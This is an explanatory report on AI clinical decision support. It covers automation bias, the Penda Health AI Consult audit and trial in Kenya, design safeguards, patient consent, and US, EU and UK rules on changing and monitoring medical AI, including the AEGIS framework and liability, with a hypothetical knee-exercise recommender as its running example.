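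Both experiments suggest that asking doctors whether explanations help is a poor way to test them. In the computer experiment, a doctor's rating of the explanations did not predict how closely the doctor followed the accompanying advice. In the simulated ward, ratings did not match how long doctors looked at each explanation. A company that reports "90% of clinicians found the explanations useful" has therefore shown very little about safety.

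### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* means accepting a computer's advice and disregarding evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

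These readers did much worse than the doctors in the simulated ward, perhaps because the errors were harder to see. A vasopressor dose several times too high is obvious to most intensive care doctors, whereas a mammogram rated one category too low may look plausible. Bad exercise advice is probably more like the mammogram error, since 40 minutes instead of 30 would not alarm anyone who did not know about the swelling.

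Other experiments had similar results. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became less accurate by 11.3 percentage points when they had advice from an AI with a systematic bias. Adding explanations in the form of images brought no significant improvement. In a 2023 article, Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

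Training in how AI works doesn't seem to be enough to keep clinicians from being misled by its errors. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the trial, stresses that using ChatGPT was voluntary, so even an optional tool can mislead people. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

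Clinicians can also trust software too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases. It also found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make an error, even though it was performing as well as expected. A physiotherapist who sees one patient's knee swell after 40 minutes of exercise might refuse that amount for everyone, including the patients it would help.

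### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The largest real-world evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat most of the patients. They use AI Consult, a tool in which a language model reviews what they have entered into the patient's record. The roles are reversed from those with the knee software, because AI Consult checks the clinician's plan.

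In the first version, the officer pressed a button to ask for advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians audit 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). The officers had followed 67 of the 115 (58%) at least in part, but had acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original plan. Follow-up reviews found no harm to patients from the potentially harmful recommendations.

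The audit report concludes that officers were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice. That may be true, but the two percentages behind this conclusion are not quite comparable. Many of the recommendations that reviewers rated as major safety concerns endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. In those cases, an officer who changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice always required a change. Officers made no changes in 62% of all consultations, so the gap may partly reflect a habit of leaving plans as they are.

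The audit also shows the kinds of model errors that local clinicians can catch. The model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the officer meant "fair general condition".

The second version runs automatically. It checks the record at key points such as diagnosis and treatment and shows a green, yellow or red signal (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025). Green means no action is needed, yellow gives advice and red is a request for review. This is a form of review by exception, because the officer can ignore green signals.

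Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this version in a randomised trial in 16 clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and serious mistakes such as a missed diagnosis. An expert panel judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

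| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool, although the raw percentages slightly favour usual care. The adjustment accounts for each patient's clinic and treating officer. Some clinics contributed very unequal numbers to the two groups, such as one with 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, so the raw percentages partly compare different clinics. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

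Experts rated the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, but patients did not clearly recover better. One possible reason is how the officers responded to the tool's warnings. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Not fully following sound advice was a bigger problem in this trial than following unsafe advice. It accounts for well over half of the unjustified decisions, even if those include every case of full compliance and every unsafe or neutral alert.

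The model was GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Better advice might change the result, but only if clinicians act on it.

### Designs that help

A simple safeguard is to ask clinicians for their own plan before they see the recommendation. The doctors in the simulated ward did this, which let them compare their plan with the software's doses. They still changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice, so writing down a plan doesn't stop the software from influencing clinicians. It also takes time, so a clinic might ask for it only when the software proposes an increase.

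The software can also warn clinicians when its advice is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. One of the two groups also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, and a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

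This is encouraging, but the physicians worked on written cases, and the trial tested the two kinds of information together. The traffic light is also automated advice, so people may trust a green light too much. The three models may also miss the same problems as the model they rate, just as the limits and the physiotherapist can both miss an unrecorded swelling.

Software can also withhold its advice. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a method that reduces automation bias by suppressing some recommendations. For the knee patients, the software could show no level when it has data on fewer than, say, 20 similar people, and the physiotherapist would then choose the level herself.

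Another approach is to offer several near-equal options, which Tang and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2020. The software shows every permitted action whose value is within a margin m of the best:

Q(s, a) ≥ max Q(s, a′) − m.

In the two-week example, starting with 30 minutes was worth 12.2 points and starting with 40 was worth 11.2. Suppose starting with 20 is worth 9 points. With a margin of 1.5 points, the physiotherapist sees 30 and 40 minutes and chooses between them. With a margin of 0.5 points, she sees only 30.

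Showing a clinician two options makes her choose between them, which gives her a reason to use information the software lacks, such as how tired the patient looked that morning. If she has no strong view, the patient loses little either way, but small losses add up. If she always picked the worst option within a margin of 1.5, the patient could lose up to 18 points over 12 weekly decisions. The margin also means little if the estimates are poor, since two treatments can look equal because the records contain almost no data on either.

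The order of the options also matters. If the highest value is always at the top, a busy physiotherapist may simply click on it. PETRUSHKA goes further by hiding the drugs' names until the doctor and patient have chosen.

Free choice between near-equal options confounds the results, so when the clinic wants to compare two levels, the software should choose between them at random.

### When oversight becomes a formality

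A clinician who approves every recommendation without reading it will be right 95% of the time if 5% are unsafe. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. The high rate in the CURATE.AI trial, for example, could mean either.

One objection to relying on human approval is that it can add little protection and may even make things worse. Designers may allow a wider safe range because they expect a physiotherapist to catch mistakes, while the physiotherapist assumes the designers have already excluded anything dangerous. If a patient gets hurt, the clinic can blame the physiotherapist who clicked "approve", even if she had only 20 seconds per patient. Her legal duties are a separate question.

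This is a good reason not to count approval as a safeguard until someone has measured how well it works. A clinic could measure this by adding test cases to the weekly list, each pairing an invented patient with a recommendation that experts agree is unsafe. If physiotherapists catch 14 of 20, their true detection rate is probably between 46% and 88%, so the clinic would need to pool several months of tests for a useful estimate. Staff should know that test cases exist, and the software must never learn from them or send them to patients.

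The clinic can also check whether refusing is as easy as approving. If a physiotherapist has to write a paragraph to refuse a level but can accept it with one click, she will accept more levels. If her manager expects her to review 60 patients an hour, she has one minute for each, however good the screen is. The clinic then has to give her more time or fewer cases, or rely on limits that apply even when nobody checks.

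### What the patient should be told and may refuse

The patient can notice problems that neither the software nor the physiotherapist detects. For example, she may know on Wednesday that her knee is swollen, when her next review isn't until Monday. To act as a check, she has to know that software is involved in her plan and that she can do less exercise or call someone without waiting for permission.

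In the Kenyan trial, patients learned during consent that an AI tool might help the clinician, but they never saw its advice and didn't know whether their own clinician had used it. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. Not showing patients the advice is fairly acceptable when a clinician talks to them and then decides on the treatment. It would be harder to defend for the knee software, which sets what the patient does every day and sometimes experiments.

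Besides giving her consent to any research, the knee patient should know:

- that software recommends her exercise level, and which information about her it uses
- whether a physiotherapist approves each level or looks only at exceptions
- when a level is partly a test, and which other level was possible
- which symptoms mean that she should stop exercising, and whom to call, including at night
- whether the software uses her results to treat other people.

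The app has to describe supervision accurately. If it says "your physiotherapist has approved this plan" when nobody has looked at it, the patient may push through pain because she believes someone has considered it. "The software has chosen this level within limits set by your physiotherapist" would be true and give her a better reason to report the pain.

The patient should be able to refuse parts of the system separately. If she doesn't want to take part in experiments, the software can always give her the level that looks best so far. If she doesn't want software to choose at all, the physiotherapist can set her plan. She can also refuse a particular level in a particular week, and that should not require a reason or count as poor cooperation. In the Kenyan audit, the researchers left out patients who had opted out of having their data used for research, and the knee clinic could likewise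 let patients opt out of having their results pooled.

These refusals affect what the software learns. If frail patients are more likely to refuse experiments, the results for 40 minutes will come mostly from stronger patients, and the software will have little data to guide treatment for frail ones. The clinic should record how many people refuse and in which groups, but it shouldn't try to improve the data by making it harder to refuse. It also needs enough physiotherapists for patients who opt out, because patients can't really refuse the software if the only alternative is a six-week wait for an appointment.

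## Regulation, and the control of changes to the software

Clinics decide how their staff supervise the software, while the law governs whether a company may sell it and how far the company may change it afterwards. At the end of 2026, medical device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom still mainly suited products that stay the same after approval, though regulators in all three were working on rules for those that change.

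### When US law treats the software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January, sets out how the agency now interprets that exclusion. Software has to meet four conditions to fall outside device law:

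1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as readings from a sensor (Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the wording).
2. It works with medical information, which according to the CITI Program includes patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a clinician's decision and doesn't make the decision for her.
4. The clinician can review the basis for a recommendation herself, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes this condition in full.

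The status of the knee software therefore depends on who uses it and what data it needs. It may fall outside device law if it uses scores that people type in to recommend a level to the physiotherapist, and shows her the reason. An app that gives the same recommendation directly to the patient is probably a device, because the exclusion only covers software for clinicians. Adding a motion sensor would probably make the physiotherapist's version a device too.

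According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single treatment to a clinician. That could help the knee software, which recommends one level. But Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises companies to expect device oversight if their software gives time-critical instructions or does not disclose its logic.

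Exploration makes the fourth condition harder to meet. If the software picks 40 minutes at random and presents it as an ordinary recommendation, the physiotherapist can't review the real basis for the choice. Labelling it as exploratory would help, but it is unclear whether the FDA would consider this enough.

### Locked products, and adapting to one patient

Most AI-based medical devices are locked after approval and don't learn from new data, as Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden told the Greek news site Newsbeast. Every improvement requires retraining and a new round of checks. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) describes software that "learns on the job" as too risky for the device market under current rules, even though new data could make it more accurate. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to approval procedures designed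 for a finished product.

A locked product can still adapt to one patient. Suppose the knee software estimates the reward of a level for a particular patient as

(4 × average of similar patients + n × her own average) / (4 + n),

where n is the number of weeks she has done that level. Similar patients average 6 at 30 minutes. If her own three weeks at that level averaged 3, her estimate is (24 + 9)/7 = 4.7. For a patient whose three weeks averaged 8, it is (24 + 24)/7 = 6.9. The two patients may get different advice, but the formula is the same for both, and the company can test it before release with any combination of results. The iLet insulin pump and CURATE.AI similarly adapt to people from their own results.

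However, if results from all patients change the 6, or the weight of 4, the company has changed the software for everyone, and the version in use is no longer the one it tested. Thompson sampling with pooled data makes such a change every time new results arrive.

A company can avoid such constant changes by collecting results all the time but releasing a new version only once a month, after testing it. It then needs permission for the monthly versions.

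### A change control plan for the knee software

In the US, a company can get permission in advance for later changes to its software with a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has approved the plan, changes within it don't need a new application. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) lists the plan's three parts under the FDA's final guidance of August 2025: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

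For the knee software, the description could look like this. The limits are invented.

| Change | Does the plan allow it? |
|---|---|
| Re-estimate the table of exercise levels from pooled results once a month | Yes, if no entry moves more than one level from the table the FDA approved |
| Change the probability of an exploratory choice | Yes, between 5% and 10% |
| Raise the ceiling, or remove a stop rule | No |
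| Change the reward formula | No |
| Add hip patients, or data from a motion sensor | No |
| Let the software act without a physiotherapist's approval | No |

The protocol could then require these steps for every monthly version:

1. Check that the new data contain the minutes patients actually did and the original times of measurements.
2. Estimate the results of the new table on patients whose data the software hasn't learned from, and report them separately for groups such as people over 85.
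3. Count how many patients would get a different level.
4. Have two physiotherapists review the largest changes.
5. Run the new version silently for two weeks.
6. Release it to a tenth of the clinics first, with the previous version ready to take over again.

The third step counts patients because a few changed entries can affect many of them. With swelling included, the table has 1,100 entries. An update that changes 11 of them alters only 1% of the table, but it could affect 30% of treatment weeks if those entries are for the most common states. For 5,000 patients over 12 weeks, that is 18,000 of 60,000 patient-weeks. The plan might limit each update to 5% of patient-weeks, or 3,000 in this example.

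The second step needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose a new version passes if it is at most 0.2 points worse than the previous one. After 12 monthly updates, the software could be 2.4 points worse than the version the FDA approved, even though each update passed. The company therefore also has to compare every version with the approved one. A limit of one exercise level a week has the same weakness and needs a similar remedy.

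The impact assessment estimates what could go wrong. If an update moves 3,000 patient-weeks from 30 to 40 minutes and the risk of a flare-up in those weeks rises from 5% to 7%, it causes 60 extra flare-ups. Releasing it to a tenth of the clinics first would reduce this to 6. But those clinics would expect about 15 flare-ups in these weeks without the update, and a rise to 21 could easily be chance. A small first release can therefore detect a very harmful update but will probably miss a slightly harmful one.

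*Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises current guidance for not specifying how companies should measure safety over time. It suggests measures such as cumulative regret, the total benefit patients have lost compared with the best option. Cumulative regret would suit software that explores, but the company could only estimate it.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) governs medical devices. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses devices before they go on sale. Afdideh and colleagues contrast this law with the most common US route, in which a company shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. EU law puts more weight on keeping the balance of risk and benefit acceptable throughout the product's life.

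The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in many medical devices. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The necessary measures depend on the risk and on how independently the system acts. Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every decision, so an insulin pump that adjusts itself could comply.

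These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. High-risk AI outside regulated products, such as credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027.

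Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and medical device law. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that the political agreement behind the amendment contained no separate approach for them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* reports that machinery got a full exemption from direct application of the AI Act. However, the amendment allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties for medical devices where device law already protects people equally well.

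The rules could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The proposal was still pending when the amendment was agreed, so a company planning for 2028 can't be sure which duties it will face.

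The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A component now counts only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. In an exoskeleton, a learned module that prevents falls would clearly count, while one that only makes walking more efficient might not. The change probably makes no difference to knee software sold on its own, because the AI Act also covers AI systems that are themselves medical devices.

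The AI Act has a provision for later changes that is similar to the US plan. Under Article 43(4), changes that a company has defined in advance and documented don't require a new assessment. Afdideh and colleagues point out that it is still unclear when other changes count as a "substantial modification", which does require one.

Companies can also use a new route for testing high-risk medical AI in real-world conditions before it goes on sale. Other laws on testing still apply, so a team that wants its software to explore in a trial can't use this route to avoid the usual rules on clinical studies.

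### Plans for reform in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its advice on a new framework on 10 September, and the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA has named ten priorities for the next year, but Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) stresses that the law hasn't changed yet. A company that wanted to sell the knee software in the UK at the end of 2026 still had to follow the existing device rules.

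Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes a recommendation to introduce change control plans like those in the US. Other recommendations would allow staged authorisation, so that a product can reach some patients under controlled conditions while the company collects more evidence (Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026)). Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* mentions an "L plate" period, named after the sign on learner drivers' cars, in which clinicians would try new models under close supervision. It also lists powers to withdraw products that stop working well and to penalise developers, and a possible right for patients to know when AI is involved in their care.

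The MHRA already tests regulatory ideas with real products in a programme called AI Airlock. *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* includes a case study on change control plans and monitoring after release, and applications for a third phase opened in October. Staged authorisation would suit the knee software because it resembles the staged testing in patients. But a company can't yet design its product around these proposals, because their details don't exist yet.

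### AEGIS

Under a change control plan, someone must still decide each month whether the new version is good enough. AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues developed at the Karolinska Institute, sets fixed rules for this decision. Newsbeast reports that the study appeared in npj Digital Medicine on 13 October 2026. AEGIS supports manufacturers' decisions and has no authority to approve products.

AEGIS divides the data into three sets. The training set grows with each round. A "golden" set stays the same and is never used for training, so every version is tested on the same data. The third set is the newest batch of data, which is used to check whether patients or measurements have changed and is then added to the training set.

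In the main test, the model detected sepsis, and its most important measure was sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it identified. AEGIS applied these rules from top to bottom:

| Decision on the new version | Main reasons in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first approved version |
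| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | A moderate change in the incoming data, or a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

AEGIS raises a separate alarm about the version already in use if that version falls below a minimum on the newest data, if it does clearly worse there than on the golden set, or if more than 90% of the monitored measurements have changed. AEGIS can raise this alarm while approving a new version, which is a reason to switch quickly. In the worst case, it raises the alarm and rejects the new version. The knee clinic would then have no version it could trust and would have to use its fallback plan.

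Afdideh and colleagues used records of 20,336 intensive care patients and set aside 4,067 of them as the golden set. Over 11 rounds, AEGIS used all four decisions. It approved the first six versions, which were trained on ordinary data from one hospital. When the researchers then deliberately mixed in patients from a second hospital, AEGIS gave conditional approval. In the last round they corrupted the data, including 80% of the labels that marked patients as having sepsis. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, and AEGIS rejected the version and raised an alarm.

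The test shows that the rules can produce every decision. It provides little evidence of how well they would detect real problems, because the researchers designed the later rounds to trigger particular decisions.

One decision also seems to break AEGIS's own rules. The first approved version had a sensitivity of 0.723. A later version with 0.702 correctly went to clinical review. The next one had only 0.697, which is 0.026 below the first version, so it should have gone to review as well, but AEGIS approved it. The thresholds for changes in the data also have a gap. A change in 30% to 70% of the measurements leads to conditional approval, and a change in more than 90% raises the alarm, but a change in 80% does neither.

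The limit of 0.015 is also very narrow. Sensitivity depends only on the patients with sepsis, so the sample for this test was smaller than the whole golden set. If about 9% of the set had sepsis, as in the first training set, that is roughly 360 patients, and a difference of five or six would send a version to review. Afdideh and colleagues call all their thresholds illustrative and recommend confidence intervals for smaller samples.

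The second test used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, with real changes in its data. The researchers first trained the model on scans from patients after treatment, then added scans from before surgery. As they added more of these, the model scored worse on the golden set, which contained only scans from after treatment. AEGIS approved 5 of the 12 versions. It rejected the last five, although they all scored above the minimum. Rejecting them protects the patients the model was originally intended for, but a clinic that now mainly sees patients before surgery might have been better off with a later version, so someone has to check whether the golden set still resembles the clinic's patients.

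AEGIS would be harder to use for treatment. A model's answer about sepsis can be checked against the patient's record, but a new table of exercise levels would have to be scored on the golden set by off-policy evaluation.

### Monitoring after release

Locked software can also get worse when the conditions in which it is used change. If a hospital starts sending knee patients home two days earlier, or replaces its pain questionnaire, the software still applies the same table, but a pain score of 4 may no longer mean the same thing.

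EU device law requires companies to monitor products after release, and Article 72 of the AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. In the US, *ClinGuard* (2026) cites 2025 guidance in which the FDA expects companies to monitor performance and check for bias across patient groups.

Suppose 5,000 people use the knee software in a year, 200 of them over 85, and 5% of patients normally have a serious flare-up. If the rate doubles among those over 85, they have 20 flare-ups instead of 10. The total rises from 250 to 260, well within normal year-to-year variation. But counting the over-85s separately would reveal the problem, because the chance of 20 or more flare-ups among them would be less than 1% if their rate were still 5%.

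Incident reports can't replace this monitoring. Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023, according to Afdideh and colleagues. The database doesn't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that doesn't count as an adverse event. If an update delayed every knee patient's recovery by a week, probably nobody would file a report.

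Falls, blood clots and other serious harm still need to be reported. For software that changes, a useful report should include the version, the recommended level, whether that level was exploratory, and what the patient did. Clinicians also need to know where to send reports. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, the 761 responses to the UK commission's call for evidence showed that many clinicians were unaware that the national Yellow Card scheme covers AI devices.

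It can be hard to find out which products contain AI. Newsbeast describes a study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database. The researchers found documented AI functions in 386 of the products, but only 28 could be recognised as AI from the database alone.

### Who answers for harm

Suppose the physiotherapist accepts the software's suggestion of 40 minutes, the patient's swollen knee gives way, and she breaks her hip. Mondaq reports that a legal taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so any claim would have to be against a person or an organisation, not the software.

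Negligence law generally asks whether the physiotherapist acted as a competent colleague would have done. If she knew about the swelling and accepted 40 minutes, the software's advice is unlikely to excuse her. If the software treated a missing answer about swelling as "no", the company bears more responsibility, especially if the fault came from an update outside its approved plan. If the clinic gave her 20 seconds per patient, it may share the blame.

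How courts would divide responsibility is uncertain. In the UK call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. According to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, members of the trade association told the MHRA that unclear liability makes both developers and users of AI fearful.

*Responsibility and Regulation* cites Smith and Fotheringham, who argue that the developer and the clinician should share the duty of care. This seems fairer than placing it all on the physiotherapist, who can't check the estimates behind 1,100 table entries. Sharing the duty also gives the developer a reason to correct faults. But if only the developer were liable, the clinic would have less reason to give the physiotherapist enough time to check.

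The UK commission recommends that manufacturers and healthcare providers set out their responsibilities in contracts. Such a contract can settle which of them pays, but it doesn't normally limit what a patient can claim, because she hasn't signed it. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024 expressly treats software as a product, so a patient injured by software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 may have a claim against the manufacturer without having to prove negligence.

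In a US dispute, a company whose software falls outside device law because the physiotherapist can review each recommendation will probably argue that she should have noticed the mistake. Her best answer would be a record of what the screen showed her that Monday, including whether it indicated that nobody had entered anything about swelling.
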